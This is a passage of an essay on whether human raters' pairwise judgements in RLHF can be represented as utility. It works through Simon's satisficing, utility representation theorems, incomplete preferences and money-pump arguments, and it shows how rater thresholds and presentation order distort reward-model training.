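# Bounded rationality and satisficing: can human raters' judgements be represented as utility?

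## Utility, bounded rationality and satisficing: the terms of the question

A rater is someone who compares or scores things. Companies that build AI systems rely on raters to judge the answers their systems write, usually by reading two answers to the same request and marking the better one. Suppose each answer runs to several pages on the tax rules for a small business, and the rater has four minutes. She reads one answer with some care, skims the other and marks a winner. The company uses thousands of such marks to compute a number for each answer, with higher numbers for better answers. That number might simply summarise what raters marked. It might also predict what the same rater would mark next week, or with the two answers in the opposite order. Or it might measure how good she would think the answers were if she had checked them properly.

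Economists call a number of this kind a utility, and the classical theory of rational choice assumes that people pick the option with the highest utility. Bounded rationality is choice by someone whose time, information and ability to calculate are limited. Satisficing is one way of coping with those limits, in which a person examines options one by one and takes the first that reaches a threshold for being good enough. Both ideas come from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1978. He offered them as an alternative to the textbook assumption that people maximise utility. Whether a utility function can still describe the judgements of people who choose in Simon's way is a separate question, and the answer depends on how some terms are defined.

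### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A menu is the set of options from which someone chooses on one occasion. A choice rule assigns to each menu the option that the person takes. Examples are "take the option with the highest utility" and "take the first option that is good enough", though the second also needs an order of inspection. A preference is a comparison of the form "A is at least as good as B". If B is also at least as good as A, the person is indifferent between them; if not, she strictly prefers A. Observers mostly see choices and infer preferences from them, which economists call revealed preferences. The inference can go wrong because a person may want one option but think another is better.

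Completeness requires that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It allows ties, but it excludes a rater who finds one answer clearer and the other more thorough, and has no view on which matters more. A small improvement separates that case from a tie. Correcting a typing error in one answer leads an indifferent rater to prefer it, while a rater who could not compare the two still cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the decisiveness that completeness requires as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". Rating software can hide incomplete preferences. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on training language models describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, with no middle. Every comparison on the eight-point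 scale yields a winner, so the record looks complete whether or not the rater had a preference.

Transitivity is the condition that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A cycle of strict preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) violates it. The condition applies to a person's preferences at one moment. Someone who favours A on Monday and B on Thursday may have changed her mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that experiments on transitivity have often failed to distinguish changes of mind from intransitive preferences. Raters work through long queues over hours or days, so a cycle in their records could be the result of either.

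A utility function assigns each option a number so that a preferred option always has a higher number, and options between which the person is indifferent have the same number. A set of judgements is representable if at least one utility function reproduces all of them. For a finite list of options, judgements that are complete and transitive are always representable. But the numbers then show only the order of the options, not how far apart they are. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the scores 3, 2, 1 represent those preferences, and so do 300, 2, 1.

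Differences in utility are meaningful only if the rater supplies more than a ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, obtained the extra information from gambles. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, and the rater is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B on every permitted scale. This works only if her preferences over lotteries meet conditions beyond completeness and transitivity. None of the rating interfaces in Lambert's lecture involves a lottery. The models that companies fit to raters' comparisons get their differences from how often raters pick one answer over another, and these differences need not match those measured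 by gambles.

### What Simon objected to

In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims, yet they quarrelled continually over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising play. The rule in economics books was to shift money until the last dollar did as much good in one use as in the other. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the managers did not follow this rule because "intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody could measure what a dollar of either activity produced, and one manager thought of a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the other thought of it as a place where children play with adult guidance.

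Simon generalised from this to a pattern that students of organisations call subgoal identification. People who cannot connect their actions to the real goal judge by a subordinate goal that they can observe, and which one they pick depends on their knowledge, experience and position. A rater who is told to choose the better tax advice, but cannot check the law in four minutes, might likewise judge by tone or layout.

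The Milwaukee puzzle became a central theme of *Administrative Behavior*, the book that Simon published in 1947. By his own later account, the book mostly described bounded rationality by what it lacks: the decision maker does not know all the alternatives, is unsure about outside events and cannot calculate the consequences. Two papers, of 1955 and 1956, added a positive account of how such a person chooses, built on search and satisficing. (The word "satisfice" dates from the 1956 paper, and the phrase "bounded rationality" from 1957.)

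Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) set out what a maximiser must be able to do. She must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs, and know either which outcome each action will bring or how probable each one is. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this, or could, in situations of any complexity, though he conceded that introspection cannot rule out some unconscious calculation. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who looks for a clearly winning line rather than the best one could get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

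That argument concerns how people choose, not whether their judgements can be represented as utility. Numbers can fit a person's judgements even if she never computed any. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953, in defence of the classical theory, that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Simon's other objection does concern representability. A person comparing two jobs looks at salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, which have no common unit. Economists usually deal with this by assuming a complete ordering of the combinations, so that some amount of salary makes up for some amount of bad weather. Simon replied that the chooser does not, in general, have a set of weights for comparing the components. If he was right, the single ranking that a utility function needs may exist only in the economist's model.

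Simon's alternative uses thresholds. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. He would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that a seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before he sees the next. With experience, the threshold rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. When options have several attributes, each attribute can have its own threshold. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research on the idea, gives the example of a house buyer with separate minimum standards for price, floor size, location and number of rooms. Such a buyer never has to decide how many square metres a better location is worth.

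Simon saw satisficing as compatible with maximising in some cases. In an appendix to the 1955 paper he derived the best acceptance price for the house on each day, which equals the price the seller can expect if he does not sell that day and sets his later thresholds optimally. To compute it, the seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. Without that knowledge, he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. In the Nobel lecture Simon allowed that thresholds which adapt in this way might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as an optimal rule that takes the cost of search into account. He claimed that people can satisfice with the information they have and the arithmetic they can do. Artinger and colleagues quote his 1985 remark that "bounded rationality is not irrationality", and contrast it with the later programme of Amos Tversky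 and Daniel Kahneman, who took departures from the classical theory as flaws in people's reasoning.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that raters prefer. The model writes two or more answers to a request, and a rater compares them. Developers usually reduce her verdict to a chosen answer and a rejected one, so "much better" and "slightly better" count alike. They then use many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a request a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones, usually using the Bradley-Terry model as the statistical link between scores and choices. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the first model so that its answers get higher scores. Representability matters when comparisons become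 scores, because a ranking by single numbers is complete and transitive even if the raters' judgements are not. If those judgements contain a cycle, the scores must contradict at least one of them, and if a rater had no preference, the scores supply one.

Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in theory justifies building a utility function. In the lecture he adds that "essentially none" of its conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one. His slide gives no measurements for these claims, and they do not all count equally against a utility function. Intransitivity would rule one out, while drift and framing would still allow a function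 on each occasion, though not the same one throughout. Having many dimensions is compatible with a utility function, since a person can care about both price and size and still rank every house. It becomes a problem only if, as Simon further claims, people lack the weights to trade the dimensions off against each other.

### Three questions about a rater's judgements

*Does some utility function fit the judgements?* This question is about a single set of judgements, as recorded. If a rater sees one pair of answers for each request and never sees the same answer twice, her judgements cannot form a cycle, so some utility function fits them even if she tossed a coin each time. A fit is informative only when the comparisons overlap, so that the judgements could have contradicted each other.

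*Does the same function still fit when order, menu, wording or occasion changes?* Suppose the rater reads the answer on the left first and marks it if it is good enough. If both answers clear her threshold, she marks A when A is on the left and B when B is on the left. A single utility function can still fit these choices if "A on the left" and "A on the right" count as different options, but that defeats the purpose, because a reward model has to score an answer regardless of where it stood on the rater's screen. Lambert also mentions that the visual display of options influences what people prefer, and that a rater's preferences may shift as she labels many examples in a row, although the developers treat her labels as independent.

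*Does the function measure what the rater would endorse with more time?* This standard is fairly definite when the rater lacks facts. Given an afternoon and the relevant statutes, she would find errors she had missed in the tax advice, and she would want her verdict to reflect them. The standard is looser when she lacks a settled preference. In Lambert's own example, from February 2025, he asked two AI models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. A reader has no fact to look up, and an afternoon with the poems might form a taste as much as uncover one. Simon similarly noted in 1955 that a creature does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

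The answers to these questions can differ. Take three pieces of tax advice, A of 900 words, B of 600 and C of 300, where the longer ones contain more mistakes, and let the same rater compare every pair twice:

- With four minutes for each pair: A over B, B over C, A over C.
- With an afternoon and the statutes: C over B, B over A, C over A.

Word count is a utility function that fits all of the rater's four-minute judgements, giving the three answers utilities of 900, 600 and 300. If she judges by length regardless of the order in which she sees the answers, the wording of the instructions or the day of the week, the same function still fits when those change. But it ranks the answers in the reverse of the order she would endorse after checking them, and a reward model trained on her four-minute judgements could match all of them by scoring length.

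## Theory: when a preference can be written as a utility function

If a rater's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, an analyst can construct a utility function by counting. This does not require finding an attribute that happens to fit the preferences, the way word count fit the tax rater's four-minute judgements. Let u(x) be the number of options on the list, including x itself, that the rater ranks no higher than x. If a rater prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and prefers both to D, then A scores 4, B and C score 3 each, and D scores 1.

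To see why counting always works, suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so the count u(x) is no smaller than u(y). If the rater strictly prefers x, u(x) is larger, because x is included in its own count but not in y's. In the other direction, if u(x) is no smaller than u(y), she cannot strictly prefer y, so by completeness x must be at least as good as y. Completeness and transitivity are also necessary. The ordering of numbers has both properties, so numbers cannot exactly match preferences that lack either one.

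### Infinite lists and finite records

Some preferences over infinitely many options have no utility function even though they are complete and transitive. The standard example is the lexicographic order on the unit square. Let each point (a, b) be an answer with accuracy a and style b, both between 0 and 1. The rater always prefers the more accurate answer and looks at style only when two answers have exactly the same accuracy.

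Suppose some u represented her preferences. For each level of accuracy a, she prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and we can pick a fraction between them. If a′ is greater than a, she prefers even (a′, 0) to (a, 1), so the fraction for a′ is greater than the fraction for a. Every number between 0 and 1 would then have its own fraction. But we can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. So u cannot exist.

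Garrett Birkhoff and Gérard Debreu found the condition that rules such cases out. There must be a countable (listable) set of options such that whenever someone strictly prefers x to y, the set contains some z with x at least as good as z and z at least as good as y. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist. Varma (1989) notes in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* that it is also sufficient for a continuous one. The unit square fails the condition because only points with accuracy exactly a lie between (a, 1) and (a, 0), so the set would need a different member for every a.

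This difficulty never arises with rating data, because a company collects finitely many judgements of finitely many answers, and on those even the lexicographic rater has a utility function. Only three things can prevent a utility function from representing the judgements: cycles, pairs between which the rater has no preference, and choices that depend on which other answers were offered.

A utility function can fit a rater's choices even if the company never showed her some of the pairs. Provided she picks a winner in every pair she sees, a utility function fits her record if and only if the record has no cycle. Without a cycle, some answer has never lost. (If every answer had lost to another, we could go from each loser to its winner, and on a finite list we would eventually return to an answer already visited, which would be a cycle.) We can construct the utility function by giving the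 unbeaten answer the highest number, removing it, and repeating with the remaining answers and lower numbers. The only effect of the unseen pairs is that more than one ranking may fit. The same test applies to the combined record of many raters, which can contain a cycle even if no individual's record does.

Economists have a similar result for shopping. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that followed from Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. A shopper reveals a preference for the basket she buys over any basket that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference if the other basket cost less. A utility function that rises with the quantity of each good fits her purchases if and only if her revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. A shopper fails this test if she buys two apples when apples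 cost $2 and oranges $1, and two oranges when the prices are swapped. Each time she paid $4 when the other basket would have cost $2, so she revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

This theorem depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits any purchases, since a shopper who is indifferent between everything could have bought anything. The same problem arises with a rater's marks. If any mark might be an arbitrary way of settling a tie, a constant utility function fits every possible record, so a cycle counts against a utility function only if the marks express strict preferences.

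### Choosing from menus of different sizes

Amartya Sen separated two conditions on how choices should change with the menu. Under one of them, alpha, someone who would choose x from a large menu would also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) gives a well-known violation, due to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner who can have chicken or steak tartare takes the chicken, but when frog legs are also available he takes the steak tartare. He infers from the frog legs that the restaurant is good, so he becomes willing to order raw beef. Similarly, a rater choosing between two pieces of tax advice could reverse her choice if a third piece alerted her to a mistake in one of them.

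Beta says that if someone would accept either x or y from a menu, then when more options are added she should accept both or neither. Another of Schenone's examples violates beta but satisfies alpha. A traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, would accept either Brussels or Korea, and would accept either Amsterdam or Korea. From all three she would accept Amsterdam or Korea but not Brussels, so adding Amsterdam to the menu of Brussels and Korea rules out Brussels but not Korea. Whether this is a fault depends on what accepting two options means. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, observe that it can express indifference, but can also be a shortlist from which the person will choose later.

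Together, alpha and beta guarantee a utility function that works for every menu. Suppose someone accepts at least one option from every menu within a finite list, and call x at least as good as y if she accepts x from the pair {x, y}. This relation is complete, because she accepts something from each pair. For transitivity, let x be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, and offer her all three:

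- If she accepts z, then by alpha she also accepts z from {y, z}. She accepts y from that pair too, so by beta she accepts y from the three.
- If she accepts y, the same reasoning about {x, y} shows that she accepts x from the three.
- So she accepts x in every case, and by alpha she accepts x from {x, z}.

A similar argument shows that she accepts exactly the top-ranked options from every larger menu. Each option's utility can then be the number of options ranked below it. Economists usually combine alpha and beta into the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she ever accepts x when y is available, she never accepts y while rejecting x when both are available.

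Whether the weak axiom guarantees a transitive ranking depends on which menus the rater faces. In Alva and Doğan's version of the theorem, it does if every trio of options occurs as a menu (or if the union of any two menus is also a menu). A rater who sees only pairs, each once, cannot violate the axiom, even if she marks A over B, B over C and C over A. If she then chose from all three answers at once, any choice would violate alpha. For example, if she picked A, alpha would require her to have picked A over C, but she picked C. Satisficing rules can also violate alpha, depending on how the order of inspection changes from menu to menu.

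### What gambles add

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to measure differences in utility, which required continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must be willing to give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough. A rater violates continuity if she would refuse any risk of a dangerous answer, however small, to get better prose.

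In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) states independence as the condition that a person who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery that gives X with chance p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with chance p and Z otherwise. The common prize Z should make no difference. Together with the other conditions, independence lets an analyst replace a prize with a lottery that the person finds equally good. For the earlier rater, A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and B is as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, so B has utility 0.9. An even chance of B or C must then be as good as a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C. Its utility is 0.45, the average of B's utility and C's.

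Someone who violates independence may still rank all lotteries completely and transitively. A utility function can represent that ranking, but it will not be an average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Raters' records involve no lotteries, so they contain no evidence about independence.

### Differences too small to notice

Ordinary utility theory assumes that a rater prefers the answer with the higher utility, however small the difference. Luce (1956) dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. In the simplest version of his theory, a rater prefers x to y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed margin d, the just noticeable difference.

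Suppose three options have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and d is 1. She has no preference between the options at 0 and 0.6, or between those at 0.6 and 1.2, but she prefers the option at 1.2 to the one at 0. No ordinary utility function can reproduce this, because it would have to give all three options the same number and also give the third a higher number than the first. If Brussels is at 0, Korea at 0.6 and Amsterdam at 1.2, the model yields the traveller's choices that violated beta.

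A semiorder contains no cycle of strict preferences, but it can produce one if another criterion decides the close cases. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and in such cases prefers less sugar. She therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. The same could happen with rating software that has no "about the same" button. If a rater settles close calls in favour of the shorter answer, and the longer answers are slightly better, her marks can form a cycle even though her sense of quality does not.

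In Luce's model, a rater prefers one option to another exactly when its utility is higher by more than a threshold d. This model is weaker than ordinary utility, but it still excludes some patterns of preference. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities of A and C differ by more than 2d. A fourth option D cannot be within d of both, so it must lose to A or beat C.

### Several utilities at once

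Thornley gives an example of a different kind of gap, using a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone with no preference between them may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar bill, even though she notices the dollar and would prefer the egg with it to the egg alone. Suppose she would also prefer the egg with two dollars to the egg with one, and still has no preference between any of these and the album. Then no semiorder with a fixed margin fits, because by the four-option test the album would have to lose to the egg with two dollars or beat the egg alone. This pattern can be explained by incomplete preferences but not by poor discrimination.

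Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and in 1962 he proposed a utility function that works in one direction only. If a person prefers x to y, x has the higher number, but a higher number need not mean that she has a preference. Economists later recovered the lost information by using a set of utility functions, where x is at least as good as y only if every function in the set ranks x at least as high as y. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) showed that preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness and the prizes meet a technical condition. They also showed that the set of functions is essentially unique.

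Suppose a rater judges answers by clarity and thoroughness and has no view on how to weigh them. Answer P scores 3 for clarity and 0 for thoroughness, Q scores 0 and 3, and R scores 1 and 1. She has no preference between any two of them. If P's clarity were raised to 3.1, she would prefer the new answer to P, but still not to Q or R. Averaging clarity and thoroughness into a single score would give P and Q 1.5 each and R 1. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that she preferred P to R.

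Lotteries make this approach look odder. Tossing a coin between P and Q gives an expected 1.5 for clarity and 1.5 for thoroughness, so both functions rate the toss above R. She should therefore prefer the toss to R, although she prefers neither of its possible results to R. This violates negative dominance, the condition that someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options cannot satisfy both negative dominance and independence.

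### Are people's preferences incomplete?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that real people lack complete orderings because some of their values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom. They think the two lives are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better. They also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what people prefer.

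The emigration example alone does not settle the matter, because a person who finds the choice agonising may have no preference or may not know which life would turn out better. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". If "x is at least as good as y" means only that she would pick x from the pair, completeness is true by definition, as in the proof about alpha and beta. The statistician Leonard Savage got a similar result by using the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete because nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other.

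The person does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, or the album to the egg alone, but does prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Savage's relation is complete here but not transitive, so the person still has no utility function.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers another defence, that people have complete preferences but make occasional random errors in reporting them. It replies that stated preferences shift systematically with how the options are presented, which random error would not explain. These shifts are good evidence against a single fixed ranking but weaker evidence of incompleteness, since a person might have a different complete ranking under each presentation.

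Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision as three steps: evaluating the options by each value separately, combining the evaluations where possible, and then choosing. They think people are usually willing to combine their values within a particular role or task, so a local utility function can describe their preferences there. On this view, a single score should represent a rater's judgement much better when they check whether a program runs correctly than when they weigh candour against kindness in advice to a grieving stranger.

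### Money pumps

Some philosophers argue that rational people must have coherent preferences, whatever the evidence shows about real people, because anyone without them can end up paying for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job offer in 1955. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. Starting with a contract for the full professorship, she pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She ends with her original contract and $60 less.

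A candidate who knew the dean's plan could see where the swaps lead and stop early. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works against someone with foresight. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So at the first offer she is choosing between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. If she prefers the full professorship to the associate post by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

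Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose someone holds the Fabergé egg and a dollar bill, and a trader offers her the wedding album for both. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The trader then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again, which leaves her a dollar worse off. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, and Gustafsson grants that she may keep the album, leaving the trader with the egg and the dollar.

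Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the possibility of loss, under which a person never chooses an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up an egg and a dollar, for example, she will not then take the egg alone. The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what she will be offered, and she can reason backwards.

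Gustafsson replies with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which only the options still open should affect a choice. He regards the egg with the dollar as a sunk cost once it is gone. He argues that accepting the album was already irrational, because the swap could leave her worse off and could not leave her with anything she prefers. He uses this rule of caution to build another money pump, in which a person with incomplete preferences has to pay. So the dispute is about separability. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice for someone who prefers one of the remaining options, because the past would only distract her. But the egg owner has no such preference, so she needs some other way to choose, and a rule that avoids a sure loss seems at least as reasonable as tossing a coin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also side with Thornley and conclude that rationality does not require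 complete preferences.

Thornley assumes that preferences are transitive, but this may be hard to maintain if they are incomplete. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* starts from the principle that a person should not prefer an option to an alternative that never does worse. It argues that any plausible decision theory that obeys this principle and allows incomplete preferences will violate transitivity, and that the resulting money pump is more serious than the one against incompleteness. Thornley's policy would not protect someone whose strict preferences were intransitive. To defend incomplete preferences, that person would then have to give a reason to reject the principle.

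Even the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences, the most secure of these arguments, concerns what a rational person would prefer. Gustafsson does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. A rater whose marks form a cycle loses no money, because nobody trades answers with her, so she gets no warning to correct them.

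## Theory: what satisficing does to choice

A utility function can fit the choices of someone who satisfices, depending on whether the order of inspection and the threshold stay the same from menu to menu, and on how much of this an observer can see. Suppose a rater has four answers to the same request. If she read each one carefully, she would rate their quality as 4 for A, 9 for B, 7 for C and 3 for D. Her threshold is 6, so only B and C are good enough. She reads the answers on a menu one at a time and takes the first that reaches 6.

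Simon's rule also has to specify what she does if nothing reaches the threshold. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) assumes she returns to the best answer she has seen, so she takes A from {A, D}. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) assumes she takes the last one, so she takes whichever of A and D she reads second.

She could also keep looking until something good enough turns up, but then she might never stop. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, study people who face an endless sequence of options from a finite set and always stop eventually. They prove that such a person has a fixed limit beyond which she never looks. If she had no limit, then for every number n, some sequence would keep her looking past the nth option. Only finitely many options can come first, so infinitely many of these sequences would share a first option, infinitely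 many of those would share a second, and so on. Following the shared options would produce a sequence on which she never stopped.

### Where a threshold could come from

In Dean's version of the rule, a fixed threshold can be the best policy for someone who must spend effort k to read each answer. She knows how quality is distributed, but learns an answer's quality only by reading it. If the best answer so far has quality t, reading another gains her the difference in quality if the new one is better, and nothing otherwise. She should read on if the average gain exceeds k.

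Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A new answer is better than an answer of quality t with probability (10 − t)/10, and is then better by (10 − t)/2 on average, so the average gain from reading it is (10 − t)²/20. If reading an answer is as bad for the rater as losing 0.8 points of quality, her threshold is 6, because the average gain at t = 6 is 0.8. If it is only as bad as losing 0.2 points, her threshold is 8.

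The threshold does not depend on how many answers remain. With one left, the calculation above applies. Suppose two are left. If the best answer she has read is below the threshold, she should continue, because even one more is worth reading. If it is above the threshold, she would stop after the next one anyway, so she faces the same decision as with one left and should stop now. Simon's house seller needed a different price for each day because he could not return to an offer he had refused. Dean cautions that the constant threshold rests on rather specific assumptions. The threshold need not stay constant, for example, if a rater learns from the first few answers what quality to expect.

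### If the order never changes

Suppose the rater always reads the answers in the order C, A, B, D, skipping any that are not on the menu. She takes C whenever it is available, because it is good enough and comes first. If C is missing she takes B, and if both are missing she goes back and takes the better of the answers that remain. The utilities 4 for C, 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for D reproduce every one of these choices, even though B is the best answer.

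The same construction works for any fixed order. Every option that reaches the threshold gets a higher number than every option that does not. Among the options that reach it, those she sees earlier get higher numbers. Among the options that fall short, better ones get higher numbers. The option she takes always has the highest number on the menu. Her choices therefore satisfy every condition for utility maximisation, and nobody could tell from her choices alone, however many were recorded, that she was satisficing.

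This utility function reflects both quality and position. It correctly ranks B and C above A and D, but it ranks C above B only because she reads C first. If she read B first, their utilities would swap. Someone who saw only her choices could not tell which of these rankings reflected her judgement.

*Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) describes an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time. Smaller airlines alleged that American and United, which owned the two largest reservation systems, were manipulating the order, and the US government later regulated the displays. The first flight may often have been the best one, so the 53% figure does not show how much the order mattered. A utility function fitted to the bookings would have combined the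 effects of a flight's position on the screen and its quality.

### If the order varies

If the order of inspection changes unpredictably from one occasion to the next while the threshold stays at 6, the rater will sometimes choose B from {B, C} and sometimes C, depending on which comes first. An answer counts as acceptable in a menu if she would take it under some order of inspection. If u is quality and τ is the threshold, the acceptable answers are exactly those with the highest value of min(u, τ), the smaller of the two numbers.

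To prove this, consider two kinds of menu:

- At least one answer reaches τ. The highest value of min(u, τ) is then τ, and the answers with that value are those that reach the threshold. She would take any of them if it came first. She never takes one that falls short, because she keeps reading until she finds one that does not.
- No answer reaches τ. Then min(u, τ) is the same as u. She reads everything and goes back to the best, which is the answer with the highest u.

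A utility function therefore represents what she finds acceptable, with values of 4 for A, 6 for B, 6 for C and 3 for D. It does not depend on the order in which she reads the answers, but it loses all differences above the threshold. Her choices would be the same whether B had a quality of 6.1 or 900. A reward model that learned this function would not reward an AI system for improving an answer beyond 6. If she took the last answer when nothing was good enough, as Rubinstein and Salant assume, the differences below the threshold would disappear as well, leaving only "good enough" and "not good enough".

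*Satisficing and stochastic choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean, 2016) uses this pattern to test satisficing when the observer sees how often a person chooses each option. If preferences are fixed and search order is random, choices can vary only among options that have some chance of being chosen from every menu where they appear, and all other choices must fit ordinary utility maximisation. In the example, the choices that vary are between B and C, which both meet this condition.

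Presentation order can distort win rates. If B comes first in 70% of its comparisons with C, it wins 70% of them, and a model that infers quality from win rates will estimate that B is better. Randomising the order removes this bias, but then B and C win equally often.

Differences between raters restore some of the lost information. Suppose the order is random, 80% of raters accept any answer with quality above 4, and 20% accept only answers above 7. The 20% always choose B because C is below their threshold. The other 80% take whichever answer comes first, which is B half the time, so B wins 20% + 40% = 60% of the time. The majority now favours the better answer, but its size depends only on how many raters find the worse answer inadequate. An answer of quality 7.1 would also beat C 60% of the time.

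This rules out an exact fit with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. B and C each beat A 90% of the time, since 80% of raters reject A and the rest take whichever answer comes first. B and C must therefore have the same score in the model, which predicts that B beats C 50% of the time, but B actually wins 60% of the time.

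### If the threshold depends on the menu

A rater might raise her threshold for a long menu because she expects it to contain something better, or lower it because she has four minutes however many answers there are. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) allows for chance variation in both preferences and attention, and uses a condition called set-monotonicity, which restricts how the chance of considering particular options varies with the menu. Satisficing meets this condition if the threshold is constant, or random with the same distribution for every menu, but can violate it if the threshold depends on the menu.

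In the first case, the threshold rises from 6 for pairs to 8 for larger menus, so the rater would accept either answer from {B, C} but only B from {A, B, C}. This violates beta, the condition that if she accepts two options from a menu, she must accept both or neither when the menu grows. No utility function can represent what she accepts, because B and C would need equal utilities in the smaller menu and unequal utilities in the larger one.

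Alpha still holds for the answers she accepts, since an answer that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one. But if a company recorded only one choice from each menu and C always came first, it would record her choosing C from the pair and B from the three, which would appear to violate alpha. The choice from the larger menu would be the better guide to quality, because the higher threshold made her distinguish between B and C.

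If her threshold falls from 8 for pairs to 6 for all four answers, she would accept only B from {B, C} but B or C from the full menu. This does violate alpha, because C is acceptable in the full menu but not in the smaller one.

Tyson's *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005) explains the second pattern by supposing that people do not always perceive their own preferences. The rater prefers B to C throughout, but fails to notice the difference when she has four answers in front of her. Tyson assumes that anyone who perceives a preference in one menu also perceives it in every smaller menu that contains both options. A later version of the theory, *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion* (2007), shows that relaxing full perception in this way is equivalent to giving up alpha.

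Tyson keeps two conditions. The first is a stronger form of beta: when a menu grows and she still accepts anything from the original menu, she must still accept everything she accepted before. The second is that her strict choices from pairs contain no cycle. For a finite list of options, these conditions hold exactly when her choices have a representation with two parts:

- a utility function f, and
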